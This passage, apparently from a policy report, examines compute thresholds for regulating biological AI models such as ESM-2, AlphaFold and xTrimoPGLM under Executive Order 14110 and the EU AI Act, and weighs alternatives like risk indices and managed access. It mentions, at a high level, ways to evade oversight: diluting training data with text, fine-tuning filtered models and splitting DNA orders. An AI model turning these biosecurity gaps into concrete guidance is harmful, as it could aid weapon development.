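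|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 and 3 | protein structures and alignments | roughly 10^23 or less | inferred from Epoch's comparison of model types |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | protein sequences | 9 × 10^22 | estimate from 6PD |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | Epoch's estimate |
| ESM3 | protein sequences, structures and other data | order of 10^24 or less | top of the range in Epoch's survey |
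| Evo 2 | DNA | order of 10^24 or less | top of the range in Epoch's survey |
| Llama 3.1 405B | text | 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's figure |
| Grok-3 | text | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch's estimate |

The entries for AlphaFold, ESM3 and Evo 2 are rough upper limits, not estimates for each model. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models, including ESM3 and Evo 2, and found reported training compute between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest biology-specific training runs were about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier language models. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold.

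The gap with language models doesn't seem to be closing. Training compute for the top protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, and for specialised models about 2.2-fold a year since 2022, though the second figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.4. Epoch AI thinks data availability and quality limit biological models more than compute does.

### What AlphaFold doesn't have to learn

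AlphaFold 2 outperformed every rival with a small fraction of the compute used for GPT-4. One reason is that it receives much of the relevant evidence as input. Before AlphaFold makes a prediction, software searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences so that matching positions form columns. If two columns tend to change together, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because evolution tends to preserve changes at one position that fit changes at the other. AlphaFold can use these patterns in the alignment to predict the protein's structure.

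Its design also builds in some geometry. In any real object, the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third, and the triangle updates help the network find distances that obey this rule. A later part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that it can move and rotate. A general-purpose network would have to learn such regularities from examples, and when Jumper and colleagues wrote, biologists had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins.

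Developers can remove some of this built-in knowledge, as they did with AlphaFold 3. Abramson and colleagues cut back the processing of alignments, dropped the rigid pieces and had the network predict atomic coordinates directly. The new model was more accurate on both single proteins and complexes. But it still processes pairs in 48 successive blocks. Like its predecessor, it also does worse on proteins with few known relatives, so the alignments still supply information that the training run didn't.

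Protein models also have a narrower task. A language model's training compute has to cover grammar, history, programming and much else, while AlphaFold's goes toward predicting protein structures. A small model can therefore be the best in the world at a task experts care about.

Even within one task, extra training improves some abilities more than others. In the first stage of AlphaFold 3's training, the model reached 97 percent of its maximum accuracy on the local structure of molecules within 20,000 steps, but took 60,000 steps to reach that level for the places where two proteins meet. Abramson and colleagues also saw some abilities peak early and then decline while others were still improving, most likely because the model had overfitted, or memorised its few relevant examples. The steps that made some predictions worse still added to F. Abramson and colleagues changed how often the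 model saw each kind of example, and used a weighted average of many scores to choose when to stop training.

### When protein models run out of new sequences

Scaling laws for language assume that a developer can keep adding fresh text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far this carries over to proteins in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*. They trained more than 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and used about 260 of them to find how best to split a compute budget between model size and data. For each of seven budgets, from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, they trained models of different sizes and noted which had the lowest loss.

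The answer depended on the training task. With P for parameters and D for training tokens, which here are amino acids, the curves were:

Predicting the next amino acid: P ∝ F^0.578 and D ∝ F^0.422

Filling in hidden amino acids: P ∝ F^0.776 and D ∝ F^0.230

With ten times the compute, a developer of a next-amino-acid model should make it about four times as large and train it on about three times as much data. A fill-in model should be six times as large and trained on 1.7 times as much data. Two protein models with the same F can therefore need quite different sizes and amounts of data. Cheng and colleagues trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model with the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and report that it did better on a range of tasks.

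Protein data soon becomes a constraint as compute grows. Cheng and colleagues assembled 939 million protein sequences containing 194 billion amino acids, after removing many near-copies. According to their fitted curves, compute-optimal training would go through the whole dataset once at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for a fill-in model, or 6 × 10^21 for a next-amino-acid model. These budgets are several times larger than any in the fit, so the exact values are uncertain. But xTrimoPGLM used about a hundred times as much compute, and Llama 3.1 405B trained on 80 times as many tokens as the protein dataset has amino acids.

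Developers can use more compute by repeating the data, but this has limits. ESM-2's developers trained it on about 20 billion distinct amino acids, repeated 45 times. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, a fill-in model with 3 billion parameters badly overfitted when trained on 13 passes through a standard database. A next-amino-acid model of the same size didn't overfit in this way, but it gained little over a much smaller one. Adding metagenomic sequences, which come from the DNA of whole microbial communities in places like soil and seawater, removed both problems.

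More protein sequences are available for training. In early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the main public databases held about 7 billion. At an average of 325 amino acids each, that would be about 2.3 trillion amino acids, well below the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama. Many of the sequences are similar to one another, and those from metagenomics are often incomplete. A growing share of new entries closely resemble old ones, so sequencing more organisms adds less new information than the totals suggest.

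A smaller study found less benefit from scale. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained models with 5 million to 650 million parameters to predict hidden amino acids, using up to 20.8 billion amino acids of training data. At every model size, the loss stopped falling at about 2.4, which is roughly equivalent to guessing among 11 equally likely amino acids. A 35-million-parameter model trained for an hour on a single H100 came close to the published results of xTrimoPGLM, which used about 400,000 times as much compute.

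This evidence is weaker than it looks. The rivals' results came from another paper and may be for different test proteins. The plateau may also be specific to this dataset and training method, since Cheng and colleagues' fitted curve predicts a loss of about 2.1 for the largest run. Serrano and colleagues also calculated some implausible optimal model sizes. For a budget of 10^17 FLOP, they recommend 50.6 billion parameters, which would leave enough compute to train on only about a thousand proteins.

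*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that protein models are undertrained even when developers train them well past the optimal point for language, and that larger models would be substantially better. The curves from Cheng and colleagues partly support this, because the loss was still falling at 10^21 FLOP, though slowly. Ten times the compute reduced the loss by 6 percent for next-amino-acid models and 7.5 percent for fill-in models, compared with 11 percent for Kaplan and colleagues' language models. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since some of the variation in proteins and in text is impossible to predict.

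### Larger models can be worse at judging mutations

More biologists want a model to predict what a mutation does than to guess hidden amino acids. The standard test of these predictions is ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments that measured the effects of altering proteins, often one amino acid at a time. A model ranks the mutations from most to least harmful, and its score is the correlation between that ranking and the measured one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

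Hou and colleagues compared models of different sizes on 154 of these experiments, mainly six versions of ESM-2 with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. The version with 650 million parameters scored higher on average than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. The developers trained the versions on about the same number of tokens, so the largest took about 23 times as much compute as the 650-million-parameter version. Other model families show the same pattern. The 3-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM beat the versions with 10 billion and 100 billion, and ProGen3 did better with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters than with 10 billion or 46 billion.

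The explanation lies in how the models score a mutation, which is by comparing the probability they give to the new amino acid with the probability they give to the original. A very small model gives many amino acids about the same probability at each position, so almost every mutation looks harmless. A very large one can give the original such a high probability that almost every mutation looks harmful. A model between these extremes gives the original a high probability at the positions that matter and a lower one at the others. Hou and colleagues found that performance peaked when a model gave the original amino acids a probability of about 0.3, whatever its size.

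One example is PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours. In the experiments, about a fifth of the mutations were harmful. The version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters reproduced this split, and its correlations were 0.55 for effects on cell growth and 0.46 for effects on the protein's stability. The smallest and largest versions scored below 0.3 on both measures. A regulator ranking these versions by F would have put the largest first, although it was about as poor at this task as the smallest, which has almost 2,000 times fewer parameters.

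Some models avoid the problem by learning from a single family of proteins. EVE, for example, is a small network that biologists train separately on the relatives of each protein they study. At the positions where each model was most confident, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful for EVE, compared with 9.0 for the largest ESM-2 and 8.5 for the smallest. For finding positions where mutations are harmful, a few thousand well-chosen sequences can be more useful than hundreds of millions of general ones.

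More data doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a small protein language model, each trained on a public database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Performance on ProteinGym rose overall but fluctuated, falling between 2018 and 2021 even as the database grew by about a billion sequences. *Protein Language Models*, the paper that introduced AMPLIFY, notes that scaling relies on the assumption that the databases accurately represent which proteins work well. The databases also reflect which organisms biologists happened to sequence.

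The evidence for genome models is thinner, but Evo 2 has ranked near the bottom on ProteinGym despite its 40 billion parameters. That may be partly because judging changes in single proteins is only one of the things a genome model can do. ProteinGym does not measure how well Evo 2 predicts the parts of DNA that control genes.

More compute still helps with other tasks. Larger protein models are better at predicting hidden amino acids and modelling structure, and the full-size xTrimoPGLM beat ESM-2 on most of its developers' benchmarks. Larger models also tend to predict the effects of mutations better once developers fine-tune them on laboratory measurements, because they no longer rely on probabilities alone to identify harmful mutations. A large model can therefore be worse than a small one when released but better after fine-tuning, which takes fairly little compute. A test of the released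 version could underestimate what its users will be able to do.

### What the final run omits in biology

Developers of biological models also run experiments that F leaves out. If Cheng and colleagues divided the 260 runs behind their curves evenly among the seven budgets, these runs took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Their 10.7-billion-parameter model had the same budget as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP by 6PD. The experiments would then have taken about three times as much compute as that final run. Cheng and colleagues may have trained fewer models at the largest budgets, which would lower the ratio. The experiments were also the point of the study, so the ratio can't be taken as typical of biological models.

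AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on predictions from an earlier version of itself. DeepMind first trained a network on structures determined in the laboratory, then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. It then trained the same design from scratch on both sets of structures, which made the network considerably more accurate. F covers only the second training. Under the EU's definition, C would also include the compute for the predictions if DeepMind kept them private, but not the training of the first network, which acted as a parent model. If both trainings took the same amount of compute, T would be at least twice F.

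Testing took further training runs. Jumper and colleagues removed parts of AlphaFold 2 one at a time to measure how much each contributed, and compared the results with the average of three separately trained networks. Some of the test structures for AlphaFold 3 were older than the end date of its training data, so Abramson and colleagues trained a separate model on structures from before October 2019 to keep the answers out of its training data. They trained another version to compare with methods that take the drug's binding site on the protein as an input. None of these models is part of the released AlphaFold 3, but all count towards T.

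Some papers state that their compute figures are incomplete. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) compares a model that generates ordinary amino acid sequences with models that generate learned symbols instead. Its compute figures cover only the training of these models, not the compute used to train the encoder (the network that first represents the proteins as numbers), learn the symbols and convert the dataset. According to the paper, the resources for these earlier stages were not equal, so two models with the same compute on its charts may have needed very different amounts overall.

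Reusing weights makes undercounting more common. In Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 models, 253 were fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those started from ESM-2. Their developers may count only their own chip-hours and leave out ESM-2's training. The survey records training compute where possible, but not compute for experiments or failed runs, so it doesn't measure the gap between the final training run (F) and total development compute (T). The ratios for OpenAI or BLOOM are a poor guide to that gap because most biological models are far smaller.

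The training FLOP count also excludes database searches. AlphaFold's developers needed these searches to build an alignment for each training protein, and users need them for each new protein. The searches take computing time, but they happen outside the training run and change no parameters.

Laboratory work has the least connection with FLOP, and even the broadest count of operations can't include it. Determining a single protein structure can take months or years. If each of the 100,000 structures known in 2021 had taken only three months, the total would be 25,000 years of work. DeepMind could download the structures for free, and AlphaFold could not have been trained without them.

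New measurements can also improve a model with almost no extra compute. The best of the 14 AMPLIFY versions reached an average correlation of 0.38 on ProteinGym from sequences alone. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to AMPLIFY's outputs and the laboratory results for 10 percent of the mutations, the correlation rose to 0.52. With 80 percent of the results, it reached about 0.675. These figures are somewhat inflated, because mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data. But more laboratory results improved the statistical model's predictions even when it was tested only on positions absent from its training data.

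Laboratory results can also carry over from one experiment to the next. Spinner and colleagues used four experiments on beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. They fitted the statistical model to one experiment and tested it on later ones, which covered nearly the same mutations. The correlation was about 0.6 with every version of AMPLIFY. Without laboratory results, it was about 0.25 with the earliest version and didn't reach 0.6 until the version from roughly 2020, after nearly a decade of growth in the sequence database.

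## How should a threshold be set for a specialised field such as biology?

Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for biology. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as amino acid chains or DNA, it was 10^23. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary then had to update regularly (Federal Register, 2023).

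A company above either limit had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the company also had to share the results of any tests it had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. A company that had run no such tests apparently had nothing to report on that point.

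### Why 10^23?

The order's reporting section gives no reason for the number. Pistillo and colleagues connect it with the fear that people could misuse specialised models to develop weapons, and with these models needing less compute than general ones. These reasons explain a lower limit, but not why it is a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Dividing 10^26 by 100 would have given a limit of 10^24.

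No known model had reached the general limit of 10^26 operations, so it applied only to future models, but the biological limit was below the compute used to train the largest protein model of the time. The drafters may have wanted information about current biological models, or they may have chosen a cautious number while they waited for evidence. The government set the number before it had the results of two studies required by the same order. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess which types of AI model might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and the National Academies were to study the risks of models trained on biological data.

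In April 2024, Epoch AI identified one biological model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that exceeded the limit by a factor of six. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the limit, and the largest version of ESM-2 fell just short of it. Epoch estimated at the time that training compute for biological models was growing 8- to 10-fold a year, which would have taken a developer from 10^22 to 10^23 operations in about a year. But growth had already slowed by then, after rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021, as Villalobos and Atanasov describe in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. At the more recent rate for protein language models, 3.7-fold a year, the same increase takes about 21 months.

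Even a model well above the limit might have gone unreported. The Chinese developers of xTrimoPGLM had finished training it before President Biden signed the order. The order also required only "companies" to report models, although it required individuals and other organisations as well as companies to report large computing clusters. On a literal reading, universities and non-profit institutes didn't have to report their models, yet Epoch AI later found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models.

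It was also unclear whether the order covered most protein models. A dual-use foundation model, as the order defined it, had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts, and few protein models fit that description. The order's temporary limits applied to "any model" that exceeded them, which suggests that they covered narrow models too, but a developer could have disputed this.

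The biological threshold ended when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. None of the EU, South Korean or state rules now in place has a similar threshold.

### How the EU treats narrow models

The European Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP, but to decide whether a model is general-purpose rather than whether it is dangerous. The AI Act's recitals suggest that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is probably general. The Commission found that such models typically take about 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed a different figure in its public consultation. It changed the figure because several of its example models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it didn't consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover. Discounting such models would make less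 sense in biology, where academic groups and research non-profits train most of the models.

Besides meeting the compute threshold, a model must generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text to meet the Commission's criterion. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is therefore not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

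Both parts of the criterion are only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both, since it generates text, but the Commission doesn't regard it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model that doesn't meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

A protein language model also produces strings of letters, which could arguably count as text. The Commission includes computer code in "text" but doesn't mention amino acid sequences. Its reason for choosing language suggests that they don't count, because people can't use them to hold a conversation or explain an argument. The answer would rarely matter, since a model that can only design proteins performs a narrow set of tasks anyway.

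### A protein model under both rules

Suppose an American company trains a protein language model with 40 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion amino acids and also offers it in Europe. Training takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6PD formula, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (P) and the number of amino acids (D).

Under Executive Order 14110, the model would have been five times over the biological limit, so the company would have had to report. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply. The model has enough compute to meet the EU's criterion, but it generates no language, images or video and is too narrow to qualify as an exception. The Commission can't designate it as having systemic risk either, because its power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP covers only general-purpose models.

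Now suppose the company replaces 60 percent of the amino acids in the training data with text from scientific papers, so that biologists can question the model in English. The model's size and the total number of tokens stay the same, so F is still 5 × 10^23. Most of the data is no longer biological sequences, so the American limit rises to 10^26. In the EU, the model now meets both parts of the criterion, and the company takes on the duties for general-purpose models unless the model turns out to be narrow. A free and open-source licence may exempt the company from much of the documentation, but not from publishing a summary of the training data.

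| Training data, with F = 5 × 10^23 | Executive Order 14110, if still in force | EU general-purpose duties |
|---|---|---|
| Protein sequences only | report | none |
| 60% sequences, 40% text | report, if "primarily" means more than half of the tokens | probably apply |
| 40% sequences, 60% text | none | probably apply |

The company could therefore have moved its model out of the American rule's scope and into the European rule's by adding text to its training data, without making the model any worse at designing proteins. A model trained on fewer protein sequences might be somewhat weaker at design, but non-specialists might find it much easier to use.

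### What does "primarily" mean for mixed data?

The order didn't define "primarily". The most obvious reading is more than half, but that still requires a unit of measurement. Suppose a dataset has 1 trillion amino acids, each counted as one token, and 800 billion text tokens averaging four characters each. The amino acids make up 56 percent of the tokens but only 24 percent of the characters. A developer could also measure the share in files, examples or training operations, and would have a reason to choose whichever unit puts the model below the limit.

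Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included large databases of protein and gene sequences, but these were a minority of the data, so the lower limit probably wouldn't have applied. A much larger model could train on far more biological data. Epoch notes that a developer with 10^25 FLOP typically trains on about ten trillion tokens, enough to include all the protein sequences in public databases. These sequences contain roughly 2.3 trillion amino acids, which would make up 23 percent of the tokens. Training on them would use about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 23 times the biological limit, but the order wouldn't have required a report.

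A rule could instead limit the operations spent on biological sequences, whatever their share of the total. This would cover Epoch's hypothetical model and remove the incentive to dilute the data with text, but it would also cover many general models trained on only a little biological data. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would reach a limit of 10^23 FLOP after training on about 41 billion tokens of biological sequences, or 0.26 percent of its training run. In the EU, such a limit would bring few additional models of that size under regulation, since they already exceed the general threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it could bring in many where the general threshold is 10^26.

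Either version requires someone to check the data. Pistillo and colleagues warn that verifying how much biological data went into a model may be technically difficult. The methods they cite require snapshots of the model from different points in its training, which only the developer has.

The term "biological sequence data" also excludes some data used in biology. Developers of drug-design tools often train on databases of small molecules, and structure models are trained on the positions of atoms. In comments on the executive order, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio named ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion as design tools that could increase the harm from biological weapons. RFdiffusion generates protein structures, so its developers could have argued that it wasn't trained primarily on sequences, in which case the compute threshold would not have applied.

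### Choosing a number

Heim and Koessler would set a compute threshold for a field only if compute is strongly related to risk in that field and the threshold wouldn't cover so many developers that the rule becomes unworkable. They are unsure whether biology meets both conditions. For specialised tools such as AlphaFold, research on scaling is scarce, data quality matters much more than it does for general models, and many developers can afford the compute. They think a threshold could make more sense for large models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, though the evidence on scaling is limited there too.

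A regulator has to start from a specific harmful capability, because "biology" covers many tasks, and compute affects performance on them differently. One example from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* is predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The regulator then needs to find the smallest model with that capability.

There may be no clear way to set a compute threshold for biology. In tests of predicting the effects of mutations, the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 did better than the 15-billion-parameter version. Training the smaller version took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so a threshold that covered it would have to be 25 times lower than the order's. That threshold would also cover many larger models that perform worse. The tests didn't measure immune evasion specifically, but they make it doubtful that a compute threshold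 could identify the models that are best at it.

The regulator may also find that no model has the capability yet. RAND published a report in August 2026 whose lead author thought AI in biology had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If no model has the capability, a regulator could set the limit at the compute of the largest model that evaluators have tested and found safe, then raise it as larger models pass.

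Suppose, however, that evaluators find the capability in a model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP and not in smaller ones. The limit has to be lower than that, because better methods will let developers achieve the same result with less compute. If the compute required halves every year and the regulator reviews the limit every two years, it should start at 10^23:

Limit = compute of the smallest capable model ÷ 2^(years until review)

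Pistillo and colleagues also mention a safety buffer for post-training improvements. If the evaluators had tested the model without such improvements, even a fivefold buffer, at the low end of the estimates the paper cites, would reduce the limit to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That limit would cover several more of the models that Epoch found within a factor of ten of the order's limit.

Heim and Koessler note that better defences can make a given capability less dangerous, which is a reason to lower the limit more slowly than methods improve, or even to raise it. They also describe a conflict that is especially sharp in biology. As training becomes more efficient, a regulator has to lower the limit to keep covering the same capability, but each reduction subjects more small laboratories to requirements they can't easily meet.

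The rule must also state which compute counts, since developers of biological models often start from existing weights. The order didn't specify whether developers had to count the compute used to train weights they inherited. If a rule counted only a developer's own operations, the developer could add a dangerous capability to a large protein model and stay far below the limit. Using F avoids this, because F includes the inherited training. It also matches how the regulator set the limit, since a limit based on the F of the smallest capable model would be too strict if developers had to compare it with total development compute (T).

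Finally, the regulator should estimate how many harmless tools the limit covers and how many dangerous ones it misses. Suppose experts have rated 57 tools and consider 13 of them dangerous. A limit of 10^23 might cover 3 of the 13 dangerous tools and 4 of the other 44. It would miss ten dangerous tools, and more than half of the tools it covered would be harmless. Lowering the limit to 10^22 might cover 6 dangerous tools and 20 others. Covering sixteen more harmless tools to find three more dangerous ones may be reasonable if developers only have to send a short notification, but it may not be if they have to pay for independent testing.

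These results are invented, but the 57 tools and the 13 that cause the most concern come from a real index. To test a limit against that index, a regulator would need the training compute of every tool, which outsiders often can't estimate.

### Rating tools individually

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, created that index to assess biological tools without relying on compute. They collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties, then scored 57 of the most advanced on their misuse-relevant capabilities and on their maturity and availability (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

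Thirteen of the 57 tools were rated red, which means action is recommended, and 15 were rated amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. At least eight of the red tools were open source. Zakaria argues that many biological tools need only modest compute and open datasets, so controls designed for large language models, such as limits on chip exports, may not affect them.

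An index can identify a dangerous small tool that any practical compute limit would miss. It also reflects how available a tool is, which training compute doesn't measure. But experts can score a tool only once they know about it, whereas a developer can compare planned compute with a limit before training. The experts in this case also scored only 5 percent of the tools they found, and new ones appear constantly. RAND is now developing a regularly updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will search for new tools automatically and refer the most concerning ones to experts. It will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND doesn't intend the result as a safety certificate.

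The index has no legal force. A legislature could change that by attaching duties to tools rated red, but developers would then need a way to challenge their scores, as they can when the European Commission designates a model. Publishing detailed scores might also help someone looking for a tool to misuse. RAND plans to publish only high-level summaries and give trusted government users more detail.

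### Controlling data, testing and access

Another option is to control the most hazardous training data. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 removed certain viral and other pathogen sequences before training. Such data is a small part of what biologists use. Epoch AI found that only 2 percent of entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, were viral, and only some of those came from known pathogens. A rule could therefore cover models of any size trained on a listed dataset without affecting most protein research. It would also avoid the word "primarily", because even a small amount of listed data would count.

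Filtering training data works less well once a developer publishes the weights because, as Epoch AI points out, another user can fine-tune the model on the missing data and recover the capability. The protection then depends on whether that user can get the data, much of which is already public. RAND's 2026 recommendations, as reported by Axios, include protecting both biological tools and datasets, which makes sense because protecting only one still allows this kind of fine-tuning.

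Capability tests would address the danger more directly, but few developers of biological models conduct them. In Epoch's survey, 2.5 percent of models had a documented risk assessment and 2.3 percent had been evaluated for dangerous capabilities. General language models accounted for most of both groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of risks and safeguards, notes that model developers have no standard capability thresholds. Without them, one laboratory might release a model that another would restrict after the same result. Evaluators also cannot prove that a designed pathogen works without making it, so they have to rely on computer tests or harmless substitutes, either of which could give the wrong answer.

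With managed access, a developer keeps control of a tool and decides who may use it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* describes a framework that combines risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and checks that users have a legitimate purpose. A university laboratory might get full use of a tool, while an anonymous visitor could not use its most sensitive functions. The developer must keep the weights private, because no one can withdraw them once they are public. Only 3.8 percent of the models in Epoch's survey are available solely through an interface that the developer can control, while about 23 percent have open weights. Managed access would therefore be more useful for new tools than for existing ones.

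Governments can also intervene after a user has designed something. Executive Order 14110 called for a framework to encourage companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. It also told agencies to require the researchers they fund to buy from companies that follow the framework. Such checks apply whichever model produced the design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that some orders still evade screening, for instance when a customer splits them up or an AI tool has altered the sequence.

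### The case for one general threshold

A single limit for all fields is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether a model belongs to biology, measure how much of its training data is sequence data, or maintain a separate limit for each sensitive field, such as chemistry. A small laboratory can tell at once that it is far below 10^25 FLOP.

General models may also contribute more to biological risk than their purpose suggests. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that general models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their examples don't prove that a novice could complete the laboratory work, but they involve abilities that a protein model lacks, such as explaining a procedure or helping someone who doesn't know what to ask.

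General models can now operate specialised ones. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, which are language models that can use software and carry out a series of steps. They asked the agents to choose suitable biological tools for given tasks, and examined how the agents worked with two tools, EVEscape and ESM3. The agents managed the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether agents could complete a harmful design, and recommend that others study the agents' design abilities. The result supports regulating the general model, since it makes the specialised tool accessible to a non-specialist.

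An expert doesn't need an AI agent to use a protein model. SecureBio warns that design tools could help skilled people make weapons more harmful than natural pathogens. A general compute threshold does not cover a small tool that these people can download and run themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes tools by function, concentrating on those that contribute to biological design, engineering or experiment planning and giving less attention to those for tasks such as classification and quality control.

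A legislature could keep one compute threshold for general models and regulate specialised biological tools by function, with experts deciding which ones need testing or restricted access. Developers of large sequence models could still be required to notify the regulator before any training run above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, since experts can't rate a model that hasn't been trained. Crossing that limit should trigger little beyond notification, because the evidence on protein models gives no reason to assume that those below it are safer.
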